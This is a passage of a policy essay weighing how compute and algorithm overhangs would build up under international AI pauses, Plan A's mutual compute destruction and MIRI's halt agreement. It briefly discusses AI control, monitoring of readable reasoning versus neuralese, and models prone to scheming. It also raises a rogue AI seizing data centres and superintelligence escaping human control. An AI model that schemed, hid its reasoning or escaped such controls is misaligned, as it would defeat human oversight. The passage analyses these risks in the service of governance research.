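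Carlsmith estimates how much safety progress would justify delaying superintelligence. Ordinary causes of death kill about 0.75% of the population each year, and Carlsmith puts the risk of other civilisational catastrophes, such as nuclear war, at about 0.1% a year. Even if safe superintelligence would remove both dangers, delay would be worthwhile as long as it reduced the risk from misaligned AI by 0.1 to 1 percentage point a year. Carlsmith thinks this would be quite easy for at least a few years, because researchers would make the easiest improvements first.

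That calculation assumes that governments start and stop the delay sensibly and that it has no harmful side effects. An abrupt opening would add the risk from the jump. For example, if five years of safety work cut the risk from misaligned AI by five percentage points, and other catastrophes added half a point in that time, the jump would have to add more than 4.5 points to make the delay a mistake. Carlsmith counts overhangs among the ways that restraint could backfire.

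*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, also expects even a crude delay to help. It puts the chance of a great future at 20% with no slowdown, 50% with a crude ten-year slowdown and 95% with a well-run ten-year version of Plan A. The crude version would rely on strict compute limits, with no exception for safety research. These are one person's judgements, and the same author warns that a slowdown can leave the world worse off if it comes too early or governments run it badly. Such a slowdown could use up political support and developers' lead over their rivals, and leave more compute available for a dangerous acceleration.

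Safety research can also be wasted if it concerns the wrong kind of system. The author's example is a long slowdown before the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Researchers would then have had to discard most of what they had learned during the slowdown. An exclusive body could reduce this problem by studying advanced systems as it built them. But if outsiders spent the ban developing a different kind of AI, the body's safety methods might not work on it.

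### What each side has to assume

The sceptics' argument could hold even if many chips sat idle, provided outsiders also needed something that took years to supply, such as experienced teams. But it depends on investors and suppliers believing that the ban will last, since those who expect an early opening have reason to keep building. It also depends on the ban reducing total demand for AI hardware, which is doubtful if companies can still make money from existing models.

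A large jump would require chips, methods, money and skilled staff to be available together, and outsiders would have to be able to combine them quickly. Anyone who argues that this jump makes delay harmful must also show that it would add more danger than the safety work removes. Supporters of delay can accept a full return to the old capability trend, but their case depends on safety research making real progress during the ban and remaining useful for whatever outsiders build afterwards.

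## The view that the stock can grow if it is held under mutual control

Some supporters of delay would deliberately let the stock of chips grow and rely on rival states to stop one another from misusing it. The fullest case for this approach is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario by six authors published in July 2026. It follows their proposal, Plan A, year by year until superintelligence arrives in 2040. They recommend the plan but do not expect governments to adopt it. The scenario is their prediction of what would happen if governments did.

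Plan A has no exclusive developer. Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and other companies keep training models, and dozens more around the world catch up with them. All of them must stay below the same capability ceiling, which the United States and China raise together. The plan therefore doesn't create outsiders as an exclusive phase would.

The authors prefer many companies partly because they fear that a race would leave a tiny group, perhaps one person, in control of the world's only superintelligences for some months, with options that would amount to taking over the world. An exclusive body would be subject to more oversight, but it too would put the most capable systems under one management. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a podcast interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's authors, describe its aim as about a decade of slower, transparent development, to give people time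 to solve alignment and spread the benefits of AI without concentrating power.

### How the agreement would work

In the scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived. *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten blog essay by a writer who contributed some of the scenario's text, argues that China might accept because its leaders would share American worries about speed, social disruption and extinction, and because China is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. The politics of late 2026 are less encouraging, and Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, thought a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but saw more hope for narrower cooperation on the most dangerous risks.

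The deal is supposed to work even if each side expects the other to cheat. The two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres that both sides' auditors could inspect. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so inspectors could follow new chips from the start. Sales records and the size of large data centres would help them find existing chips, and by the proposal's estimate they could find 98.5% of those. The two sides would also need technology to monitor what each data centre was doing, which Astral Codex Ten expects to take one or two years to prepare.

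Companies would have to publish all their AI research. From the early 2030s, they would train stronger models as the two governments raised the ceiling, and make them available worldwide. Other countries would follow the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to the models and a share of the wealth.

The governments would stop raising the ceiling in the mid-2030s, when AI systems were about as capable as the best human experts. Researchers would use those systems to work on alignment inside heavily guarded data centres. Safety would then depend mainly on *control*, which means keeping AI systems in conditions where they could not do serious harm even if they tried.

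Around 2040, if people had become very confident that the AI systems were aligned, they would give the systems the final say over a few critical matters, such as the use of nuclear weapons. Human leaders would still run ordinary policy. In the scenario, the systems begin an intelligence explosion soon afterwards. Astral Codex Ten says that this timing is for the sake of the story, and that people should let the systems wait until 2100 if necessary.

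The human-run part of the deal has to be fairly short because agreements break down over time. The START nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia held for a few decades but expired in 2026 after tensions over Ukraine, and the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. A country that hid 1.5% of its chips might be able to start its own intelligence explosion after somewhat more than a decade. Better chips and algorithms would also eventually put dangerous models within reach of an academic laboratory, much as Bostrom fears they would reach consumer hardware during a long pause. The same limits would apply to an exclusive phase.

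### Why the plan adds hardware

Plan A gets most of its capability gains from more computation and deliberately slows the adoption of new methods, mostly for safety. Many current models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer, and people or other AI systems can check it for signs of trouble. Developers with plenty of hardware could get more capability by building larger models of this kind, but if hardware were scarcer, they would have more reason to use smaller, more efficient models that reason in "neuralese", streams of internal numbers that people cannot read.

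Tom Davidson, who criticised Plan A in the dry tinder essay for Forethought, accepts that hardware growth is probably the safer way to gain capability and considers this a major advantage. Davidson adds that researchers will eventually have to learn to align neuralese systems, because a permanent ban would leave a permanent stock of unused methods. Under Plan A, they would have help from highly capable systems that were easier to align.

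More hardware would also allow more safety research. Astral Codex Ten describes a scenario in which billions of expert-level AI systems work on alignment while systems from other companies and countries monitor them. Companies that were no longer racing would have little reason to give up readable reasoning for better performance. But this benefit depends on the written reasoning accurately showing how a model reaches its decisions. If that stopped being true of larger models, the case for adding hardware would be much weaker.

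Growth also has a political benefit, because it would give voters a lot to lose if the deal ended. In the scenario, AI takes over most white-collar work, and each citizen receives a dividend that rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for extreme deflation. But uneven growth could undermine the deal. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%, the American economy would be about nine times larger relative to China's after ten years. The plan would therefore restrict AI-driven industry to special economic zones that all the parties monitor.

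Hardware growth also makes small secret projects less threatening, because they can't use the extra chips in monitored data centres, whereas new methods can leak to them. In the forum discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one of the plan's authors argued that a secret cluster of 100,000 chips would give a country little advantage under Plan A. Such a cluster might matter much more if everyone else had dismantled their chip industries. If hidden chips made up 1.5% of the total at first and the legitimate stock then grew a hundredfold, the hidden share would fall to about 0.015%.

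A critic in the same discussion thought that Plan A was more vulnerable to secret projects. If one of them built a smarter AI than anyone else had, that AI might seize some of the legitimate data centres and robots. It would have much less to seize in a world with few of either. Both arguments can be right, because as the legitimate stock grows, small projects matter less but the security of the stock matters more.

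### Keeping new methods below the ceiling

Governments can count chips, but to enforce a capability ceiling they must also judge what each new method does. A commenter in the AI Futures Project discussion imagined a case in which they fail to do this in time. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about a technique that makes its model smoother to use. Academics notice that the model also seems smarter, though standard benchmarks don't show it. European and American companies copy the technique before the American regulator, which has 200 staff and many other complaints to handle, raises the matter with India. Later tests suggest that the technique may make models more prone to scheming, and heads of government have to negotiate its removal.

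The commenter doubted that this kind of regulation could slow progress by more than half. If methods would otherwise triple in efficiency each year, progress at half speed would still make them 243 times as efficient after ten years, on top of any growth in hardware.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives a technical reason for similar doubts. Many algorithmic improvements bring larger gains at larger scale, so adding hardware could make existing methods more valuable even while regulators held back new ones. According to the note, this pattern is moderate evidence that limits on algorithmic progress will not work without limits on compute.

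Compulsory publication might slow research a little, since a company gains less from an idea it has to share. Critics in the AI Futures Project discussion replied that companies would still benefit from being first and that many researchers want to publish. They also worried that people could use published techniques to make existing open-weight models much more dangerous. One participant reported that Romeo Dean, a co-author of the plan, had agreed during a podcast that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulation.

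Secrecy has its own problems. One of the plan's authors argued that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to assess AI's risks and companies' safety claims. Another participant pointed out that if only the American and Chinese governments knew of an extremely efficient algorithm, each could run it without the other knowing. An exclusive body that shared its methods with member governments but not with the public would face the same danger.

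### Mutually assured compute destruction

To deter cheating, Plan A relies on *mutually assured compute destruction*. Each country would put nearly all its data centres where its rival could destroy them. In Davidson's description, the American data centres would be in Mongolia and the Chinese ones in Canada. Chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the rival country to keep running. If either country found that the other had broken the deal, it could stop the messages and destroy the other's data centres. Chip factories and robots would have to be equally exposed, because a country that kept them could quickly replace its losses.

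In an earlier proposal, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) described Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states would use the existing weaknesses of AI projects to preventively sabotage any rival that tried to dominate the world through AI. Under Plan A, governments would instead agree to make their data centres vulnerable before anyone broke the rules.

Each country would also keep some compute in *cold storage*, beyond the reach of this threat. According to Davidson, the stored compute would be split in the same shares that countries held before the deal: 80% for the United States, 8% for China and 12% for everyone else. By 2040, the shares of all compute would be 35%, 20% and 45%. If both sides carried out the threat, they would return to roughly the old balance of power. They would also lose most of the overhang, provided the stored compute was small compared with what they had destroyed.

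Cold storage should make the deal more attractive to the United States, which could recover its old lead in chips if the agreement failed. But it gives China less reason to carry out the threat, because the destruction would reduce China's compute relative to that of the United States from a little over half to a tenth.

### Whether the threat would work

The threat can deter cheating only if the other side would notice a violation in time. An intelligence explosion might take only days with the compute that Plan A would eventually allow, so Davidson thinks even a few days' delay in detecting it could be too long. The monitoring would also have to work against a government that was trying to defeat it, perhaps with the help of millions of expert-level AI systems. Davidson proposes safeguards that would stop AI systems everywhere from helping to defeat the monitoring, but this is complicated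 because the people who strengthen the monitoring also need to study its weaknesses.

The response would have to be quick as well, and a violator might have prepared to defend its data centres. Davidson suggests that no country should have a military presence near its own data centres. A third power at the frontier would make a response harder. If some of Europe's data centres were within American reach and the rest within China's, neither country could disable all of them alone. The United States would have to trust China to act, but China might cooperate with Europe against the United States instead.

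Davidson worries most about whether a government would carry out the threat. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation stops a country from attacking, but under Plan A it could stop a country from punishing a violation, because that country would expect to lose its own data centres in return. Once factories and robots were included, the two sides would destroy most of their physical economies. The violator might also keep the better models and methods it had already developed, so the destruction would not make the race even again.

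A government would probably accept such losses only if it was convinced that a fast intelligence explosion was intolerably dangerous. Later leaders might disagree, and companies would press them not to act. Davidson points out that Nvidia successfully lobbied the American government to remove export controls on its chips when much less was at stake.

One possible remedy is to let highly reliable AI systems destroy the data centres without human approval. This would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could then ruin both economies. Governments would also have to give AI systems this power well before 2040, the date by which, under the plan, people will hopefully be able to trust AI with such decisions.

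Participants in the AI Futures Project discussion disagreed about how much countries would want to cheat. One thought that governments willing to accept such strict controls would be too afraid of AI to start a secret project. Another replied that frightened governments would agree on a lower ceiling, and that each could still gain an advantage by exceeding it. The response to this was that countries sometimes keep their commitments even when they could gain by breaking them. But the plan tries to avoid any need for trust, so it would have a serious weakness if its final threat depended on that kind of good faith.

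Davidson also worries about who would win a race if the deal collapsed and nobody destroyed anything. Plan A would give China nearly as much compute as the United States and access to the same algorithms, so China would be much better placed than it is now. Davidson still expects the plan to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it raises the risk of Chinese dominance, but leans towards starting with limits on hardware and slow progress in software.

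The team behind the plan is not certain that it is the best approach either. One member wrote in the forum discussion that dismantling the chip supply chain might be as good as Plan A or better. *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026), written the day after the scenario came out, called for other groups to work out competing plans in similar detail.

### What carries over to a planned opening

The threat of mutual destruction enforces rules that opening would end. An outsider that began a large training run on opening day would break no rule, so nobody would have grounds to destroy its data centres. If the controls ended on the same day, outsiders could use everything they had accumulated as the deterrent disappeared. Plan A largely avoids this problem because humans would hand important controls to trusted AI systems before the intelligence explosion. An exclusive body could do the same only if it had built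 such systems before opening and its members were willing to rely on them.

During the exclusive phase, threats against outsiders might be more credible than threats between the United States and China, because the body would not necessarily lose its own data centres when it punished an outsider. It could also start by withholding the messages that kept the outsider's chips running, which would do no lasting damage. Davidson's doubts about willingness would still apply if the outsider was a great power, or a member state that hosted many of the body's data centres. Outsiders would need some similar power over the body to restrain it in return.

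The eventual jump could be smaller if the body set a shared limit for outsiders and raised it as it learned to make stronger models safe. Outsiders would then be closer to the frontier when development opened, and regulators would have years of experience with these outsiders' models. But the body would lose much of the lead that gives it room to slow down. Many companies would also be just below the frontier and ready to pass it together, which is the crowding that Ord warns about.

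Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a more modest plan in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Companies would disclose how they divide their compute among customers, safety work and research on stronger models, and independent auditors would check the figures. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year, which governments could use to prepare something like Plan A. These audits would show an exclusive body how much compute outsiders could switch to frontier training after opening, but would not reduce it.

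Cold storage would be useful mainly as insurance against an early collapse. A state might be more willing to join the project if it knew it could recover its old share of the world's compute. But if opening went ahead as planned, the stored chips would add to the overhang unless their owners agreed to keep them out of use.

The safety case for more hardware applies best to the body's own work. Without competitors, the body could use a growing stock of chips to build large models with readable reasoning. Once frontier development opened, competition would resume, and outsiders would have plenty of chips and good commercial reasons to adopt more efficient designs whose reasoning people could not read. To prevent this, rules about readable reasoning would have to outlast the monopoly.

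A planned end could also turn into a breakdown if members disagreed about whether the conditions for opening had been met and one of them started early. Davidson's concerns about detection and speed would then fully apply, and the stock of chips would probably be at its largest. The violator would start only a few weeks or months before a lawful opening, but if Davidson's estimates are roughly right, that could be long enough for an intelligence explosion.

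## The view that the stock itself should be kept small

If developers have few extra chips and few new methods when a ban ends, they cannot jump far, whether the ban ends by plan or by collapse. Some people who want to stop AI development would therefore restrict hardware and research as well as frontier training. The most detailed such proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, published in November 2025. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) had already outlined the underlying sequence, in which countries would build the ability to monitor and restrict dangerous AI work and might later use it to impose a worldwide moratorium.

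MIRI's agreement is a halt led by the United States and China, with no exclusive developer. Its rules for everyone are much like those outsiders would face in an exclusive phase, so most of its reasoning applies to those outsiders too. The main difference is that an exclusive body would need its own chips and research.

### What the MIRI agreement would restrict

The agreement bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, the same limit that Hausenloy and colleagues suggest for MAGIC. It also bans more than 10^23 FLOP of further training on existing models. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and developers may use only methods on an approved list. A technical body could make exceptions for safe work, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles.

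These training limits create an overhang immediately, because they are set below the current frontier and do not reduce the stock of chips, ideas or capital. By MIRI's figures, 100,000 H100 chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in under three hours. In a hundred days they could perform almost 10^27 FLOP, so a company that owned them would have an overhang of nearly three orders of magnitude on the day the agreement began. The other provisions are meant to stop anyone from using that overhang and to keep it from growing.

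Some of the measures deal with existing chips. Within 120 days, each country would have to place every cluster larger than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) in a declared facility under continuous inspection. Companies would still own their chips and could keep running existing models for customers. Inspectors might, for example, slow the connections between chips, since training needs much faster connections than inference. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch the chips off. These measures would make the chips harder to misuse but leave their number unchanged.

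Factories could also keep making AI chips, as long as inspectors tracked each one to a declared facility. A council, at first just the United States and China, could cap annual production at a level that replaced ageing chips and allowed modest growth for approved uses. MIRI says the cap is meant to prevent stockpiling that would help a country build superintelligence quickly after leaving the agreement. The cap limits the stock of chips more directly than any other provision, but it is optional. Without it, the stock could grow under supervision, much as it would under Plan A.

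The research bans cover better training methods, ways to train across scattered sites, more efficient AI chips and better techniques for making them. MIRI would prefer not to restrict research but thinks that a limit on computation would fail without such bans. It cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 243 in five years. A cluster of 16 H100s, small enough to escape inspection, takes two years to perform 10^24 FLOP. After those five years, the same cluster could reach the same capability in about three days.

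Progress can also come in sudden steps. By the same estimate, the invention of the transformer cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. A completely different approach to AI might need far fewer chips from the start.

MIRI thinks governments could enforce the research bans because so few people do this work. It estimates that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred are probably critical. Officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Governments could also pay researchers to do other work, as an international centre did for former Soviet nuclear scientists in the 1990s.

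Capital gets the least attention. The agreement forbids anyone to fund banned research, and a production cap would leave investors with fewer chips to buy. But their money would still be available when the restrictions ended. In the forum discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, one participant wanted to make it illegal to found an AI company, invest in AI research or pay an AI researcher, but even those rules would only send the money elsewhere temporarily.

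Together, the restrictions could greatly slow the growth of an overhang. In the earlier two-year example, better chips, better methods and a larger budget multiplied an outsider's effective compute by 54. That factor would fall to 3 if chip designs stood still, a production cap stopped the outsider from buying extra chips with the larger budget, and the research bans halved the pace of progress in methods. The restrictions would not remove the overhang of nearly three orders of magnitude that existed on the first day.

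### How the agreement would end

The agreement has no expiry date, though its members would review it every three years. MIRI suggests that they might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had a years-long record of solving problems and broadly agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence. Lifting them would also require strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored AI project. The halt might therefore lead to something like an exclusive phase before open competition.

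A country could leave on the same grounds as under Miotti's draft treaty, but it would have to give twelve months' notice instead of six. During that year, it would have to give up its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment, or permanently disable them. After it left, other countries could still act against it, including with military force as a last resort, if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence.

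On paper, this prevents the sudden opening that Miotti's withdrawal clause would allow, but a powerful country might keep its chips anyway. MIRI acknowledges the problem and points to North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear programme despite sanctions. It says negotiators could add stronger safeguards, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters.

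The duty to surrender hardware also applies only to a country that leaves while the agreement continues. If the members jointly lifted the restrictions, they would keep their data centres, and the frozen stock of chips would become available to all of them at once.

### Dismantling the chip supply chain

MIRI considered a harsher version, in which governments would destroy existing chips and close the factories that make them. A country that broke the rules might then need a decade or more to rebuild, giving others much longer to intervene. MIRI concluded that inspectors could probably track chips well enough, and that the extra time was not clearly worth losing all the chips' useful applications.

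The AI Futures Project's scenario includes an alternative called Plan S, a full shutdown of AI development, which the project describes as a serious proposal that might even be better than Plan A. The usual objection is that the shutdown would eventually break down and the race would resume. In the project's discussion, a participant suggested that governments guard against this by destroying many of the existing chips, factories and extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. They would also destroy the equipment used to build those machines and disperse the teams who understood them. Even if every country then tried to restart at full speed, the participant expected that rebuilding the industry and training frontier models again would take 10 to 20 years. Governments could use that time to revive the agreement.

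An essay from April 2026, *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, explains why this might be feasible. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, is perhaps a few years ahead of its closest competitors in making the most advanced chips. It depends on lithography machines from a single Dutch company, which gets its lenses from a German one. Governments could buy out these companies and pay people above the market price to hand in chips missing from the records. They might also have to monitor former industry workers, but the essay expects this to fall far short of mass surveillance. It also warns that the plan becomes less effective as chips spread and models become more powerful.

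One of the scenario's authors replied that dismantling the industry would make hidden chips more valuable. In the 2040 this author imagined, the economy has recovered and talks about a safe restart are getting nowhere. A secret project with 100,000 chips has improved its methods by one or two orders of magnitude since 2030. It is a few years from automating AI research, and would probably have superintelligence a few years later. By then it might have almost the only large cluster in the world.

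The participant who had suggested dismantling thought such a project was unlikely to survive that long. They put the chance of spies finding it at over 70% and expected other countries to bomb it if that happened. Chips also seem to wear out after about five years, and the project would have nowhere to buy new ones.

The point about wear is helpful but uncertain, because companies now also replace working chips when better ones appear, and they would stop doing so. A hidden stock of 100,000 chips is plausible. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

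The two sides are also worried about somewhat different dangers. MIRI says that risk depends on the number of unmonitored chips as well as their share of the total, because anyone with enough of them could build a superintelligence that escaped human control. Destroying the industry does not increase that number, and makes it very hard to replace chips that fail. The AI Futures author was more concerned about the advantage that hidden chips would give the country that owned them, which depends on how many chips everyone else has. Dismantling the industry therefore looks better to someone who mainly fears misaligned AI than to someone who mainly fears that one government will dominate the rest.

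Participants also disagreed about what a long shutdown would achieve. One argued that a deal brings much less benefit if nobody builds more capable AI during it or uses such AI for useful work. The advocate of dismantling replied that the world might become a better place to develop AI. If the great powers of 2126 were as friendly as France and Germany are now, a slow restart would be much safer. Others hoped that biotechnology could make people more intelligent in the meantime, though the scenario's lead author thought that large gains across the population would take at least 40 years.

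### Freezing hardware and letting software advance

Tom Davidson's essay for Forethought proposes a less drastic way to limit hardware. Governments would ban building chip factories and increasing compute, then let AI capabilities rise slowly through better software. This is roughly the opposite of Plan A. Limiting compute would make an intelligence explosion slower if the agreement failed, and would give each country less reason to fear that a rival was about to start one.

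Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer. The argument for starting with software is that it keeps more options open. Over time, people will learn whether inspectors can reliably detect violations, whether governments can eliminate secret projects and whether they would be willing to let AI systems enforce the deal. If software proves too dangerous, for example because nobody can tell whether models that reason in neuralese are aligned, governments can add chips instead. But if they start by adding chips and then find they can't detect violations quickly, they will have to destroy data centres and factories that have become enormously valuable, which Davidson expects them to be very reluctant to do.

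Reversibility is also one of Plan A's four principles, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The plan is for the rival powers to destroy the compute added under the deal if it breaks down. Davidson's argument is persuasive to the extent that governments would hesitate to do this.

But adding hardware later would be slow, as Davidson acknowledges, and slower still if experienced engineers had left the industry. Software is easy to add but almost impossible to remove. A government can demolish a data centre, but it can't make people forget a published method or recover every stolen copy. Starting with software therefore keeps the decision about hardware open but makes some decisions about ideas very hard to reverse.

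Davidson recognises that software would probably leak to secret projects, and suggests three partial remedies. Legitimate developers could improve their security, favour methods that work well only with very large amounts of compute, and design their software and chips together so that the software runs badly on other hardware. During an exclusive phase, the last two would help only while outsiders lacked suitable hardware. If the body's chips or designs went on sale after opening, outsiders could use the methods too.

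The other major drawback is that alignment might be harder. Developers with a fixed supply of chips would have to turn to neuralese sooner than under Plan A, and with help from less capable models. Davidson replies that they could take their time over it if the slowdown was more stable.

Governments would also have to keep software progress slow, and several participants in the AI Futures Project discussion doubted that governments could do this. One trusted governments much more to control physical objects, such as factories and lithography machines, than to judge new algorithms. Another favoured a variant called Plan A*, in which governments would severely restrict the supply of chips and accept whatever software progress still took place. This participant thought the shortage of compute would slow software progress enough to gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

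### What a small stock would cost

MIRI acknowledges that under its proposed agreement, the world would give up benefits from more capable AI, the United States would lose its technological lead, inspections might expose secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. People could still use existing models and build narrow systems for fields such as medicine. The loss would therefore at first mostly be missed improvements, but over several decades those improvements could be worth far more than the services people kept.

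In the forum discussion, the advocate of dismantling first guessed that it would cause a stock market loss at most twice as large as Plan A's. Another participant thought this was much too low, because delaying enormous economic growth by a hundred years should cost investors far more than twice as much as delaying it by ten. Plan A would also allow considerable growth during the delay. The advocate accepted the point but still expected Plan A's initial crash to be 30% to 50% as large as the one from dismantling, since investors would not know whether the pause would ever end.

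Supporters of strict limits say that ordinary consumers would notice little. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a companion page to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for a worldwide halt, expects minimal effects on consumer hardware if governments monitor the relevant facilities and prevent new ones. The April essay goes further, saying that reversing a decade of progress in AI hardware would mainly deprive consumers of AI itself, because phones and laptops have barely improved. The claim that consumers would notice little is more plausible for monitoring factories than for destroying them. Inspectors can tell an AI chip from a phone chip, but some of the same manufacturing processes produce both, so destroying the factories would affect both.

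The limits on research could be more intrusive than the controls on chips. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares Plan A's chip rules to American controls on addictive medicines. Factories and pharmacies must register and submit to inspections under those controls, yet a month's supply of Xanax costs only $14. Most people might find chip tracking under MIRI's agreement similarly tolerable. But the agreement would also ban teaching or publishing certain ideas, and officials would question researchers about their work. Those powers are closer to the secrecy rules for nuclear weapons, and would apply to a field whose knowledge is already widespread.

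Whoever enforced such rules would also gain a lot of power. *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* makes this objection to control of the world's compute supply in general. MIRI replies that an unrestricted race could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence, which would be worse. The objection is stronger for an exclusive body, which might control both the world's chips and its most capable AI.

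An exclusive international project could not dismantle the chip industry without limiting its own work. If it wanted to expand, as Forethought's project would, the factories would have to stay open and their engineers would stay in practice. Outsiders might own few chips when development opened, but they could order more from a working industry instead of waiting 10 to 20 years for someone to rebuild it. A project that accepted a fixed supply of chips could keep the industry small, but it would then have to advance through software, and its discoveries might become the largest part of what outsiders could use after opening.

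## Would chips and capital keep accumulating under a ban?

People who predict a large jump and people who predict a small one disagree first about whether outsiders would keep buying chips during an exclusive phase. Current figures give both sides some support. Most AI chips are used for work that would remain legal under a ban on frontier training, but chip purchases have recently grown so quickly in large part because a few companies are racing to build better models.

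### How fast the stock is growing

By the end of 2025, chip designers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100s, three times as many as a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Perhaps 12 to 16 million of these H100-equivalents were running, since new chips take months to install. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed by that of the H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3.

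The capacity sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. If sales keep growing at this pace, the total stock will soon grow at about the same rate.

Part of this growth comes from better chips. Epoch AI estimates that computing performance per dollar rose by about 49% a year between 2023 and 2025, with a plausible range of 36% to 66%. It rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over the market. Progress over the longer run has been slower. Some past gains also came from doing arithmetic with shorter numbers, and Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) finds little room left for that, because common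 formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4. A projection that assumes 49% annual growth for five years is therefore probably too high.

The rest comes from spending. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on equipment and buildings in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, as Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *Follow the CAPEX*. They plan to spend $720–740 billion in 2026 as a whole. Meta (2026) told investors in July that it expected to spend $130–145 billion, and has since raised the bottom of that range to $135 billion. Fitzgerald expects the four companies to spend about $1 trillion in 2027.

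After that, analysts expect spending to level off even without a ban. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives the consensus forecast for hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data centres. Their spending rises from $777 billion in 2026 to about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then stays between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion until 2030. Level spending would still enlarge the stock for years, because each year's purchases would add to it and each dollar would buy more.

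### Which demand would survive

Companies rarely disclose how they divide their chips between training and inference, so the best evidence is indirect. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. With the frontier labs inside Google and Meta, the total is probably still less than half. That total includes the chips these companies use to serve customers. If half of their compute went to research on stronger models, as in Gan's model, a ban on frontier training would end the current use of less than a quarter of the world's AI chips.

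The other chips do many kinds of work. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to customers and runs Google's models for them. In mid-2025, Meta used about half of its chips to select posts and advertisements for its users. Smaller developers train and run their own models, and other companies run open-weight ones. Biologists, roboticists and makers of image and sound generators need chips too. Both MAGIC and Forethought's project would allow nearly all of this, though Forethought's higher limit would leave smaller developers much more room to train.

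Under a ban, inference should be the largest remaining source of demand for chips. S&P Global (2026) reported in March that customers wanted more AI capacity than cloud companies could supply, and that inference would probably bring in more revenue than training in the long run. Chip rental prices rose by about 30% in 2026. In such a market, other users would quickly take up chips that a ban freed from training. When xAI had spare capacity, it agreed to rent Anthropic a whole data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of another, for up to $15 billion a year.

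Demand for frontier training runs and most of the experiments that lead up to them would disappear. Companies would also have less reason to order compute in advance for models they have yet to build. These changes would affect the growth of computing capacity more than the existing stock. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. It could afford this because customers rushed to buy its newest models for programming and other long tasks. In the first quarter of 2026, its annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion. A company that could sell only models below a fixed limit might still gain customers as people found new uses for them, but its revenue would be unlikely to grow that fast again.

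A later ban would remove more of the demand for chips. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, Anthropic and OpenAI start with 20% of the world's compute and increase their supply a third faster each year than everyone else. They hold 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five. By then, the chip industry would depend on a few frontier developers, and the sceptics' prediction of a slump would be much more plausible than it is now.

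Cheaper inference could slow the accumulation of chips. Meta expects to make its Muse models more than ten times cheaper to run within a year. Chips are also improving faster at inference than their raw speed suggests. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for compute, partly because that capacity also depends on memory and on communication between chips. If customers' use of AI grew more slowly than these gains, outsiders would need fewer new chips and would have more old ones to spare for training when development opened.

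### How long chips stay useful

Epoch AI estimates that an AI chip typically lasts three to six years, and Alphabet assumes six in its accounts. Developers stop using chips for frontier training sooner, because newer chips do more work per dollar and per watt. For leading designs since 2017, the median time from a chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5. If better chips came more slowly during an exclusive phase, old ones would stay competitive for longer. Even so, most of the chips that outsiders owned at the start of a five-year phase would be worn out or outdated by the end, so the overhang would consist mainly of chips bought later.

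Retiring old chips hardly affects the stock today, because most chips are less than two years old, but it would matter if purchases slumped. If chips last five years and outsiders start with 20 million H100-equivalents, they would have to buy 4 million a year to keep their stock from shrinking. The world added about 13 million in 2025, so purchases would have to fall by about 70% before the stock stopped growing. The loss of frontier training alone seems unlikely to cause such a large fall, though it could happen if governments limited chip production or if the body bought most of what the factories made.

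### Cash, buildings, power and factories

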